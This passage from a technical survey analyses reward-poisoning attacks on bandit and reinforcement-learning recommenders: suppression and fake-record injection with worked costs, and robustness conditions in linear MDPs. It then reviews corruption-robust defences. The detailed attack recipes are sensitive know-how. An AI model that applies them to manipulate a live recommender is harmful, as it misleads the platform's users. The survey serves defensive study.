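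The argument is simplest when the attacker knows every arm's true average reward. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts slightly more than that arm's lead over the target from the reward, so the target looks like the best arm. Because an efficient bandit learner tries each inferior-looking arm only about log *T* times in *T* rounds, the attacker has to intervene only about log *T* times per arm.

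Raising the target's rewards would take far more fake feedback. If the attack works, the learner picks the target in nearly every round, and the attacker has to inflate the reward each time.

A real attacker doesn't know the true averages, so they can't tell how much to subtract. Subtracting a fixed amount works only if it exceeds the largest lead any arm has over the target. In a simulation where the better arm led by 1, subtracting 1.2 succeeded and subtracting 0.8 failed. Jun and colleagues instead have the attacker estimate the averages from the rewards seen so far, allow a margin for error, and lower each non-target reward just enough to make that arm look worse than the target. They prove that the total amount subtracted still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds against UCB, and against ε-greedy if its exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*.

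In simulations with two arms, ε-greedy chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB chose it in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 without the attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the start, when the attacker lowered the better arm's average. After that, the learner rarely chose the better arm.

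Jun and colleagues assume this attacker has a lot of access. It can alter rewards where a distributed system matches them to choices, or where the system passes them to the component that updates the policy. Their analysis also doesn't limit how much the attacker can change a reward.

### Adding records instead of rewriting them

Zeng and colleagues remove both advantages by allowing the attacker only to inject fake data. They count an attack as successful if the learner picks the target in all but a sublinear number of genuine rounds, while the number of fake data points and their total distance from the true averages also stay sublinear.

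The central result is a suppression lemma for UCB. Let $\hat\mu_K$ be the target's average and $N_K$ its number of records. Let β(*N*) be an error margin, such that the average of *N* genuine rewards very probably lies within β(*N*) of the true mean. The attacker picks a number δ₀ > 0 and calculates a benchmark,

$$\hat\ell_K=\hat\mu_K-2\beta(N_K)-3\sigma\delta_0$$

If the fakes bring a rival's average down to the benchmark or below, then with high probability UCB will not pick that rival again before round

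$$\exp\left(N_i\,\delta_0^2\right)$$

where $N_i$ is the rival's number of records, fake ones included.

The 2β term covers how far the target's average might later drift down. Even after that drift, the rival's average trails the target's by at least 3σδ₀, so UCB can pick the rival only once its bonus has grown to 3σδ₀. Setting $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$ equal to 3σδ₀ gives log *t* = $N_i\delta_0^2$, so the time UCB avoids the rival grows exponentially with its number of records, $N_i$. With δ₀ = 0.2, 346 records are enough to keep the rival from being picked for a million rounds.

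In the simplest attack, the attacker waits until a rival has log *T*/δ₀² records, then adds enough fakes of the lowest valid value to bring the rival's average down to the benchmark. If a rival with 346 records averages 0.8, the benchmark is 0.3 and the lowest value is 0, that takes 577 fakes. The number of fakes grows only with log *T*. Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker who has to spread the fakes over small batches, with waiting periods between them, needs a number of the same order. A mixture of fake values also works if its average is below the benchmark, but it takes more records.

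The attack also needs room beneath the target, because no valid fake can pull a rival's average below the lowest valid reward. The formal condition is

$$r_{\min}\le\mu_K-3\beta(1)-3\sigma\delta_0$$

where $\mu_K$ is the target's true mean. Clicks cannot satisfy this. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and a 5% allowance for failure, 3β(1) is about 5.4, and the mean of a 0-or-1 reward is never above 1. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition will do in practice: the benchmark has to lie above the lowest reward by some fixed margin at the moment of injection. Only this weaker version can apply to clicks.

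Even so, the attack needs many records when click rates are low. If the target's rate is 5%, a rival's average can trail it by at most 0.05, because the average can't go below zero. UCB keeps trying the rival until the rival's bonus falls to about that size, which takes around 12,400 records per rival over a million rounds. With a hundred rivals, the attack would need more records than there are rounds, so a requirement that grows sublinearly can still be enormous for a particular campaign.

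Zeng and colleagues extend the argument to any learner that gives an arm only a limited number of further tries once its average stays below the best. This covers Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and picks the highest draw, and ε-greedy. If ε-greedy keeps its exploration rate fixed, however, suppressed items keep collecting genuine feedback at a steady rate, which the attacker must keep offsetting. In the example with A and B, a fixed rate of 1% gives A about 5,000 showings per million rounds, and holding A's average at 5% takes one fake per showing. The number of fakes therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, but about 5,000 per million rounds would hardly deter an attacker.

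Genuine feedback can also reach a suppressed item from outside the recommender, as when people find a video through search, a creator's page or a friend's message. The main analysis assumes that this doesn't happen, but Zeng and colleagues also consider the case where it does. If the outside feedback grows sublinearly with the number of rounds, the amount of fake feedback the attacker needs still grows sublinearly too. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the fake feedback may have to as well. This may be the most useful point in the paper for a real platform, because if the system also learns from reactions outside its own feed, suppressing an item there doesn't stop genuine feedback from correcting the system.

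They tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, with the least popular as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB picked the target 99.68% of the time, whether the fakes came all at once or in batches of at most ten. When they inserted the same fakes for each film at random times, the target's share was 0.02%. The timing accounts for the whole difference, probably because a rival that is only partly suppressed keeps getting shown, and each showing brings genuine feedback that dilutes the fakes.

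Nine rivals with 346 showings each account for 3,114 rounds, nearly all of the missing 0.32%. After the first fake feedback on a rival arrived, UCB never showed that rival again.

The only real data in this test, however, are ten average ratings. The researchers simulated every reward from those averages, so the test includes no individual viewers or changes in taste. The timing rule also relies on the learner's current count and average for each film, which an outsider would have to estimate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their learner accepts all feedback without filtering or auditing it, and that a learner built to tolerate corrupted rewards could behave quite differently. They also note that their model has no user identities, collaborative filtering, or risk of detection for the attacker. They leave contextual bandits and multi-step learners as open problems.

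### Fakes planted before launch

Platforms usually initialise a learner with old data, which an attacker may be able to reach without having access to the live system. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. The attacker adds fake but valid records to the old log before launch, and all the data the learner receives afterwards is genuine. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of fake records.

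Their main result concerns targets whose true average is close to the lowest possible reward, which is where the earlier attack runs out of room. The attacker can make room by promoting the target. Suppose fakes lift its average to a height ρ above the lowest reward and have to keep it there for *T* rounds. Genuine feedback on the target will keep diluting them, so the number needed is about *Tρ/R*, where *R* is the range of valid rewards. The greater height also makes the rivals easier to suppress. Each of the *K* − 1 rivals needs enough records for its bonus to fall below ρ, and that number is 9σ² log *T*/ρ². The total is

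$$\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}$$

The first term rises with ρ and the second falls. At the value of ρ where the sum is smallest, the first term is exactly twice the second, so two thirds of the fakes promote the target and one third suppress its rivals. The total grows in proportion to

$$T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$$

Zeng, Poon and colleagues also prove that any attack that gets UCB to choose such a target in every round after launch needs, with high probability, at least this much fake feedback, apart from terms that become negligible as *T* grows. Any attack that achieves the minimum must split its fakes in roughly the same two-to-one ratio. If the target's average is well above the lowest reward, suppression alone is enough, and the fake feedback needed drops back to the order of *K* log *T*.

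For ten arms, a million rounds and 0-or-1 rewards, these formulas give a best height of about 0.08 and a total of about 124,000 fakes, or 12% of all the records. For a billion rounds, the total is about 14 million, or 1.4%. Forcing an unpopular item into every recommendation therefore takes far more fakes than one might expect from the logarithmic results for better-liked items.

To illustrate the theory, the researchers used films from a larger MovieLens dataset and counted ratings of four stars or more as 1 and the rest as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669. UCB chose it in every round after launch, in every repetition. Under an alternative attack, which only pushed rivals down while the learner was running, the learner still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds. As in the earlier test, the rewards came from a simulation based on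 average ratings.

The result helps explain why sellers who manipulate reviews so often buy praise for their own products, even though attacking competitors was the better strategy under the older theory. One favourable review improves the target's position against every rival at once. The result also brings the theory closer to systems that alternate between training on logs and live use, as Ben Ayed and colleagues' recommender does, although an attacker on such a system could add new fakes before each round of training.

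The analysis assumes that the clean log is small, with a fixed number of records per arm however long the learner runs, and that the learner treats every record as genuine. It also assumes that the attacker knows the log, the algorithm and the total number of rounds. It is unclear whether a larger clean log would help the defender. More genuine records make the averages harder to move, but they also shrink the rival arms' exploration bonuses, so the attacker needs less fake data to offset those bonuses.

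### Learners that plan over several steps

An attacker has to change the Q-values to redirect a learner that plans ahead in a Markov decision process (MDP). *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that in one class of MDPs, some attacks cannot succeed if the total tampering grows sublinearly with training time, even when the learner has no special protection.

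They study linear MDPs, in which a list of *d* features, φ(*s*, *a*), describes each pair of state and action. The reward is linear in those features, with weights θ, and so are the probabilities of the next state. The learner runs through *T* sessions (the paper calls them episodes) of fixed length. The attacker's target policy π† specifies an action for each state that the policy reaches. As in the work of Jun and colleagues, the attacker rewrites genuine rewards.

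To find out whether the attack is possible at sublinear cost, one looks for false reward weights θ† that make the target policy win by the largest possible margin ε:

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon^*=\max\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ \epsilon+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)\\ & \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta\\ & \|\theta^\dagger\|\le\sqrt d\end{aligned}$$

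The first line requires the target action's Q-value to be at least ε higher than that of every other available action *a*, in every state the target policy visits. The second line keeps the rewards of the target actions at their true values, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights at each step. The optimisation problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

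Whether the attack can succeed depends on the sign of ε*, which is unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy. If ε* is positive, some set of false rewards makes every target action strictly best, and the attack is possible at sublinear cost. If ε* is negative, some alternative keeps a higher Q-value whatever the false rewards. If it is zero, the attacker can achieve at most a tie, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show isn't enough. They call the environment intrinsically robust for that target policy when ε* is zero or negative.

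The positive case works much like the bandit attack. The attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. Each departure adds at least ε* to the learner's regret under the false rewards, so the learner departs at most as many times as its total regret divided by ε*. If its regret grows sublinearly, so does the number of rewards the attacker changes. For example, a learner with a regret of 10,000 over a million sessions would depart at most 100,000 times if ε* is 0.1, and at most 20,000 times if ε* is 0.5.

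An attack can be impossible when items share features. Take a one-step example with a comedy video, a cooking video and a video that is half of each, described by the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). For any weights, the model's estimate for the mixed video is the average of its estimates for the other two, so it can't exceed both. No false reward can make the mixed video the unique favourite, so ε* is zero. If the target is the comedy video, the attacker can lower the weight on cooking, without changing the weight on comedy, until both other videos have lower estimates, so ε* is positive.

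The second constraint can also protect an item. If a rival has the same features as the target at twice the strength, and rewards are positive, the rival's estimated reward is always twice the target's. To rank the target above the rival, the attacker would have to change the target's own rewards, and keep doing so in nearly every session.

The restriction that protects the model in the mixed-video example would also prevent it from favouring the mixed video even if real viewers liked it best. A platform could fix that by giving each video its own identifier feature. This would also limit the spread of false reward to other videos, as in the soundtrack example, but it would give the attacker a separate weight to manipulate for each video. Making a model richer so that it can represent viewers' tastes better therefore also lets an attacker teach it more falsehoods.

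The linear MDP theorem extends earlier results. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that, for one-step problems, it gives the same conditions as Wang, Xu and Wang found for linear bandits in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2022). It also covers MDPs in which every combination of state and action has its own weight. Earlier work on these MDPs found targets that an attacker cannot reach when the change to each reward is limited.

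### How much reassurance intrinsic robustness gives

The theorem calls an environment attackable if the attack can succeed at sublinear cost against every learner with sublinear regret, so one resistant learner is enough to prove that an environment is not attackable. For this proof, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, a multi-step relative of UCB that estimates Q-values by ridge regression and adds an exploration bonus. Its resistance is striking because it has no specific defence against false rewards. But the proof doesn't show that other standard learners would also resist in the same environment.

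Robustness is also specific to one target policy. A seller who wants a video in more feeds would accept any of a vast number of policies, and only one of them has to be attackable. The researchers extend their program to sets of similar policies, provided that all of them visit the same states. Policies that lead viewers through different states need separate checks, and a large recommender would have far too many to check.

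The experiments used simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, and none involved a recommender. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. Different training runs on the same task produced different features, and the program classified some of the resulting models as attackable and others as robust. Robustness here is therefore a property of the learned model, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it may not hold for the underlying environment.

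They then attacked 100 models of each kind for each of three tasks, over up to 20,000 sessions. Where the program predicted success, the learner adopted the behaviour the attacker wanted in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The remaining 7% to 12% would worry a defender, because those models were classified as robust but still learned the attacker's behaviour.

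The classification is also less reliable near the boundary. In artificial MDPs with ε* between −0.1 and 0.1, adding substantial noise to the reward weights reduced the program's accuracy to 60%, while accuracy in clear cases stayed at 98% or more. Errors in the features did more damage, and even small ones often reversed the sign of ε*. To rely on a negative ε*, a platform would need a clearly negative value and a very accurate model of its environment.

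An attacker who doesn't know the environment can try to estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a two-stage attack that does this, and prove that the amount of fake feedback it needs grows as $T^{3/4}$, under several further conditions on the learner and the states it visits. If their procedure finds no attack, the environment may still be vulnerable to an attack with a different design.

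### From rewritten rewards to fake accounts

All the multi-step results above assume an attacker who can overwrite real users' rewards. Someone with a thousand fake accounts cannot do that, so the theorem doesn't automatically show that their attack would succeed or that it would fail.

When ε* is positive, an attacker who can rewrite rewards waits for the learner to depart from the target policy and replaces the reward for that step. An attacker with only fake accounts has to leave the genuine reward in the log and outweigh it with extra records. The bandit results suggest that the number of fakes could still be sublinear, since the learner departs only a sublinear number of times and a fixed number of fakes might offset each departure. But the fakes have to carry valid values, and the false weights in the program may require rewards lower than any the platform accepts. The accounts also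 have to reach the right states, so in a recommender each one would have to build up a suitable history before its reaction counted where the attacker needed it.

When ε* is zero or negative, fake accounts can do some things the rewriting attacker cannot. They can react to items the learner has seldom shown, and their sessions can mislead a multi-step learner about which states follow which actions. The theorem covers only false rewards, so it does not guarantee that intrinsically robust environments in general will withstand injected sessions. Some should, as in the mixed-video example, where the model's formula keeps the mixed video's estimate halfway between the other two whatever records anyone adds.

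## Theory: learning rewards that tolerate some fake feedback

Some attacks on bandits need little fake feedback because the learner gives a fake record the same weight as a genuine one. Robust reward learning estimates rewards with methods whose error stays bounded when a limited part of the feedback is false. The simplest version replaces the ordinary average.

### Robust averages

In the earlier example, 20 fake clicks raised item B's plain average from 5% (10 clicks in 200 genuine showings) to 13.6%.

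We can now split the records into ten groups, keeping each account's records together, and take the median of the groups' click rates. Suppose each group has 20 genuine showings with one click. If the fakes come from two accounts in different groups, with ten clicks each, those two groups have a rate of 11/30, or 36.7%. The other eight stay at 5%, and so does the median. But if the attacker spreads the same twenty clicks across twenty accounts, two in each group, every group has 3 clicks in 22 records, or 13.6%, and the median is no better than the plain average.

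The median depends on how many groups are contaminated, not on how many fake clicks each one holds. Two accounts could add a thousand clicks each without moving it much, while five accounts in five different groups are enough to shift it. Using more groups forces the attacker to spread fakes over more accounts, but it also leaves each group with fewer records and a noisier rate. Estimates for rare reactions suffer most. If 1% of viewers share the item, 200 showings produce about two shares, so at least eight of the ten groups have none and the median share rate is zero.

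Trimming, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, is worse for clicks. Even with no attack, trimming the highest 10% of B's 200 records removes 20 records, including all 10 genuine clicks, so the trimmed average is zero. Fake and genuine clicks are both recorded as 1, so no rule that uses only the values can distinguish them.

A platform can also count each account only once per item. Twenty fake clicks from two accounts then count as two, and B's rate is 12/202, or 5.9%. Twenty fake clicks from twenty accounts still raise it to 13.6%. Grouping and counting by account both force the attacker to get more accounts instead of just adding clicks, so they help only if accounts are hard to get.

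### What a robust bandit guarantees

A learner that keeps choosing items needs to limit how much reward it loses over time. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the model that most later work follows. In each round, the learner first sets a probability of choosing each item. The attacker sees these probabilities and the genuine rewards, and may change the rewards. The learner then draws an item and sees its reward, which may be false. The total corruption *C* is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker made to any item's reward in that round. If rewards are clicks, *C* is the number of rounds the attacker tampered with.

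The aim is a learner whose regret is at most its ordinary regret plus *aC*, for some constant *a*. Such a guarantee rules out the sublinear attacks. If an attacker keeps B (5%) ahead of A (10%) for nearly all of *T* rounds, the learner loses about 0.05*T* clicks, so once the ordinary regret is small by comparison, *C* must be at least about 0.05*T*/*a*. With *a* = 1, that is 50,000 false clicks per million rounds. Promoting B to a greedy learner took about 55,600. The threat models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that against a robust learner, suppression no longer works with few false clicks and the attacker needs roughly as many as promotion takes.

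No learner can avoid a loss proportional to *C*. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) prove this briefly in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Suppose everybody clicks on one video and nobody clicks on the other. In each of the first 2*C* rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. This takes about *C* changes and makes the two videos look identical. The learner therefore picks the wrong one about half the time and loses about *C* clicks, even if it knows *C* in advance.

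Some older algorithms, such as Exp3, appear to avoid this loss because their regret grows only like √*T* however much the attacker changes, but that regret counts false rewards as real. In the coin-tossing example, apparent gains in the falsified rounds offset Exp3's losses in the genuine ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that for fake reviews and click fraud, only the genuine rounds should count. When regret is measured this way, the loss of order *C* returns. Counting only genuine rounds seems right for a recommender, since real users gain nothing from rewards that bots report.

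### From multiplying the loss to adding to it

Lykouris and colleagues begin with an algorithm that shows all items in turn and drops one when its confidence interval, the range in which its true average very probably lies, falls wholly below another's. After *n* showings, false rewards totalling *C* can shift an item's average by at most *C*/*n*. So they widen the interval on each side to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n}$$

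where *K* is the number of items and δ the allowed chance of failure.

The wider interval loses the platform clicks even if no attack comes. To tell A from B, the platform needs the two *C*/*n* terms to add up to less than the gap of 0.05. With *C* = 100, that takes 4,000 showings of B, on top of what ordinary noise requires, and loses about 200 clicks. The platform also has to know *C*, or at least an upper limit on it.

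To avoid both problems, Lykouris and colleagues run about log *T* copies of the algorithm side by side, which they call layers, and use layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Layer 10 gets about one round in 1,024. An attacker who falsifies 1,000 rounds therefore reaches it about once, and it learns almost as if there were no attack. When a slow layer drops an item, all the faster layers drop it too. Until then, though, the faster layers may go on showing a bad item for about a thousand rounds for each round the slow layer gets. That is why *C* multiplies the ordinary regret. Leaving out logarithms, the bound is

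$$K\,C\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is item *i*'s gap, the amount by which its average reward trails the best item's. (With no attack, the regret falls back to nearly the usual level.)

Gupta and colleagues made the cost of corruption additive. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs that grow up to about fourfold each time. It estimates each item's gap from the previous epoch alone, then shows the item a number of times proportional to one over the square of the estimated gap. It never drops an item for good, so a falsely suppressed video keeps getting some genuine viewers, and estimates spoiled in one epoch get fresh data in the next. The regret is of order

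$$KC+\sum_i\frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

again without logarithms.

The factor *K* arises when the attacker hides the best item's rewards for a whole epoch, so that all items look equally good. BARBAR then gives every item the same large number of showings, which makes the next epoch about *K* times as long, and it loses about (*K* − 1)*C* in that epoch alone. Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor could be removed. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove it by fixing the lengths of the epochs in advance, so false rewards can no longer lengthen them. Apparently inferior items get their showings as before, and the remaining rounds go to the item that did best in the last epoch. The loss from corruption falls to order *C*. Another family of algorithms had already reached that order, but they solve an optimisation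 problem in every round, which Hu and Chen's method avoids.

The constants that Gupta and colleagues use in their proof can make BARBAR slow to learn. Suppose a recommender has ten videos, one with a click rate of 10% and nine with 5%, and runs for 100 million rounds with a 5% allowed probability of failure. With those constants, BARBAR shows all ten videos equally often for about the first 37 million rounds, because its estimates of the gaps between their click rates stay below the algorithm's floor. Compared with always showing the best video, this would lose around 1.7 million clicks even without an attacker. An engineer would choose much smaller constants, but the proof would then no longer apply.

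Many platforms also update their policy only occasionally, which gives each false record longer to do damage. Hu and Chen analyse a version that can change its behaviour only between *M* batches of rounds, and the corruption term becomes $C\,T^{1/(M+3)}$. Over a million rounds, this term is $10C$ with three batches and about $3C$ with nine.

### When the attacker sees the choice first

In the three models above, the attacker must commit to the false rewards before the learner draws an item, whereas Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the item first. Zeng and colleagues point out that defence theorems typically assume the weaker attacker, who commits before the draw.

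Suppose the best video has fallen to 1% of showings, and the attacker wants to keep genuine clicks on it out of the data. An attacker who must commit in advance has to tamper with about 100 rounds for every reward the learner records for that video, while one who sees the learner's choice first tampers with only one. The layers also give less protection against an attacker who sees the choice. If a video appears after the fast layers have dropped it, a slow layer must have chosen it, so the attacker can save the whole budget for the slow layers, which were meant to be hard to reach.

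The factor *K* also returns when the attacker can see the learner's choice. Suppose one video in ten always gets a click and the others never do. Whenever the learner shows the good one, the attacker erases the click, until the budget of *C* runs out. The learner sees only zeros and cannot tell which video to try *C* times, so it wastes several times *C* rounds on the other nine. An attacker who commits in advance would have to erase the good video's click in every round, whether or not it was shown, and would exhaust the budget after *C* rounds. Hu and Chen's improvement applies only to this weaker attacker.

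Fake accounts only partly fit this distinction. A bot that reacts to recommendations in its feed sees the learner's choice before responding, so theorems about the stronger attacker cover it. Each item shown to the bot in a session is one falsified round, and *C* is at most the number of rounds in which bots take part. A bot that likes videos nobody recommended to it falls outside both models, because the learner never chose those videos. If the platform learned only from reactions to its own recommendations, the theorems would cover more of the attack, but the platform would lose the outside feedback that can get a suppressed video recommended again.

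### Down-weighting uncertain records

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) deals with the stronger attacker when the learner predicts rewards by ridge regression on *d* features. Earlier methods widened the exploration bonus by an amount proportional to *C*, as if every false reward could fall on a record with the greatest possible leverage. This added a term of about $dC\sqrt T$ to the regret.

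He and colleagues instead reduce the leverage. They give a record with features *x* the weight

$$w=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}}\right)$$

where *V* again measures the evidence the log holds about each combination of features. Records about familiar features keep full weight. A record about unfamiliar features, which would otherwise move the estimate most, counts for less. With these weights, false rewards totalling *C* can shift the prediction for any choice *z* by at most

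$$\alpha\,C\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$$

The ordinary exploration bonus has the same form, with a factor of order √*d* in front. Setting α in proportion to √*d*/*C* therefore makes the effect of the attack about as large as the uncertainty the bonus already covers. The regret is then of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, and no method can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors.

In the soundtrack example, with a penalty of 100, the square root is 0.032 for a soundtrack with 900 records and 0.1 for one that has never appeared. With α = 0.032, the familiar soundtrack's next record keeps its full weight and the new soundtrack's first record counts for about a third. One fake like then raises the new soundtrack's weight from 0 to about 0.003 instead of 0.0099. The rule reduces the effect of a genuine first like by just as much, because it doesn't take into account whether a record is suspicious.

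To choose α, the platform has to know *C*. If it doesn't, the algorithm from He and colleagues can be set to keep its near-optimal regret as long as *C* is at most √*T*. They prove that above this limit, every algorithm with near-optimal regret when there is no attack can suffer losses proportional to *T*. The tolerated share of false rewards shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Over a million rounds, the limit is 1,000 units, or 0.1% of rounds if each false reward changes a click. Over a billion, it is about 31,600 units, or 0.003%. An algorithm can tolerate more only if it has higher regret when there is no attack.

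Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, accept that trade. Their algorithm restarts the learner at fixed intervals, and each time a second bandit chooses the attack budget (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on) to prepare for. It does not require *C* as an input, and with a finite set of items it also handles falsified descriptions of the choices, which is close to profile pollution. Its regret is of order $\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4}$, plus a smaller term, so it grows faster than the usual √*T* even when *C* = 0.

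Not knowing *C* matters much less when the attacker doesn't see the learner's choice. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) quotes a bound of order $d\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$ for that case. The bound held for contexts drawn independently each round, and the paper extends it to contexts that follow a Markov chain, which is closer to a feed that the same viewer keeps returning to. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) allows much more general reward models than linear ones, but assumes the attacker picks the corrupted rounds before learning starts. Its bound grows with the square root of *TDC*, where *D* measures the complexity of the problem.

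A regret bound is uninformative when it exceeds the largest possible regret. With ten videos at the same click rates as before, the largest possible regret is 50,000 clicks over a million rounds. The table omits constants, logarithms and smaller terms, and sets *K*, *d* and *D* to 10.

| Method | Bound on regret | Attacker sees the choice first? | *C* at which the attack term reaches 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
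| Lykouris and colleagues | $KC\sum 1/\Delta_i$ | no | 28 |
| Gupta and colleagues | $KC+\sum 1/\Delta_i$ | no | 5,000 |
| Hu and Chen | $C+\sum 1/\Delta_i$ | no | 50,000 |
| He and colleagues, *C* known | $d\sqrt T+dC$ | yes | 5,000 |
| He and colleagues, *C* unknown | $d\sqrt T$ while $C\le\sqrt T$ | yes | guarantee ends at 1,000 |
| Ding and colleagues, *C* unknown | $\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4}$ | yes | already above it at 0 |
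| *Taming the Monster Every Context* | $\sqrt{TDC}$ | no | 250 |

With the real constants, every threshold would be lower. Where the bound is empty, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the algorithm may still work.

Researchers have since extended these guarantees to other kinds of data. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) covers rewards with occasional extreme values, which might suit watch time better than clicks. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) covers ranked lists that users read from the top until they click on something. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers a harder setting in which even the uncorrupted rewards need not have fixed averages.

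*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) compares a robust method with an ordinary one in a simulation where the learner had to collect reward without using up limited resources. The learner was given an upper limit on the corruption, which a platform would rarely have. With no attack, both methods lost 0.756% of the attainable reward. When the attacker falsified 1,000 of 20,000 rounds, the ordinary method lost 2.008% and the robust one 1.333%, so the robust method avoided a little over half of the additional loss.

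### Checking a few rewards

A platform that can check some of its feedback can do better than the *C* limit. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2022) let the learner check the true reward in some rounds. Their algorithm, Secure-UCB, uses these checks to keep its estimates accurate. It restores the usual logarithmic regret however much feedback the attacker falsifies, and the expected number of checks also grows only with log *T*. Few checks are enough because an efficient learner seldom tries an inferior item. Rangi and colleagues also prove that on the order of log *T* checks are necessary.

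The number of checks needed still depends on how close the items' click rates are. Separating rates of 10% and 5% over a million rounds takes roughly log *T*/Δ², or about 5,500 checks per item. That is manageable for ten videos but not for a catalogue of millions. If the platform can make only *B* checks, a second algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, limits the regret to about the smaller of *C* and *T*/√*B*, provided the attacker cannot see which item the algorithm chooses. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the bound stops growing once *C* passes about 10,000.

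The theory also assumes that every check succeeds and reveals a true reward, but a fake account has no true reward. At best, the platform can detect that a like came from a bot and discard it, and a well-made bot may pass the check.

### Hedging the response

Estimates can be wrong without doing much harm if the policy reacts to them gently. A learner that always shows the best-looking item goes from never showing B to always showing it as soon as B's estimate passes A's. A smoothed policy shows each item with probability proportional to

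$$e^{\hat\mu_i/\tau}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the item's estimated reward and the temperature τ sets how gently the policy responds. With τ = 0.05, B gets 27% of showings at its true rate. After the 20 fake clicks, it gets 67%. Raising an estimate by *x* multiplies the item's odds by $e^{x/\tau}$ and can do no more than that.

Without an attack, however, the platform still gives 27% of its showings to the worse item, which loses about 13,400 clicks per million rounds. With τ = 0.02, that loss falls to about 3,800, but the same attack raises B's share of showings from 8% to 86%. Smoothing also keeps showing A to genuine viewers, so its estimate can recover from suppression.

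Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, hedge more selectively, by working out what the attacker probably did. They assume an attacker who changes the rewards of an MDP as little as possible while making a target policy the best by a set margin. Such an attack leaves a trace, because it pushes strong rivals down only until they trail the target by exactly that margin. Ma and colleagues' simulated attack fits this pattern, with the promoted article ending at 0.605 and the two genuine favourites at 0.604.

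The defender considers every set of true rewards that could have led to the rewards it sees, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. In the one-step version, if the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes, each rival at the margin may have lost some unknown amount, and the target has gained the sum of those amounts. Showing the target more often than one of these rivals could then make the true reward arbitrarily low, because there is no limit on that rival's true lead. The best policy therefore shows the target and the rivals at the margin equally often. For the three articles above, it earns at least (0.097 + 0.604 + 0.604)/3 = 0.435 on average, whereas a learner that trusts the poisoned scores earns 0.097.

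Banihashem and colleagues also prove performance bounds for multi-step problems, including when the defender doesn't know the margin. But the inference depends on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. An attacker who pushes the rivals down slightly further leaves no trace, and this takes only a small additional change. Fake accounts would rarely leave a trace either, because they add whole clicks and likes and cannot fine-tune a reward.

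### Learning from a fixed log

All the bandit methods rely on being able to show an item again and see what happens, which an offline learner cannot do. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) let an attacker change a share ε of the records in a log. They prove that in a linear MDP with *d* features, no method can guarantee a gap from the best policy smaller than order *d*ε, even if the attacker changes only rewards. With 50 features and 1% of the records corrupted, *d*ε is 0.5, on a scale where a single reward is at most 1.

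Zhang and colleagues' method learns Q-values backwards from the last step, as usual, but replaces each ordinary regression with a robust one that tolerates a share ε of bad data. If the log covers some choices poorly, the method also subtracts a penalty from their estimated values, whereas UCB adds a bonus. The penalty steers the policy away from actions with little data, and its size depends on ε because it must account for the attack. They also show that when coverage is poor, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε. Online learners can adapt to some extent, because further genuine feedback can reveal their mistakes.

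A recommender's training logs can't realistically cover all the choices well when the catalogue has hundreds of millions of items. Without good coverage, the platform needs to know the share of fake records, which attackers try to hide.

### Certificates

A regret bound limits the total loss, while a certificate guarantees only that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular output by more than a stated amount.

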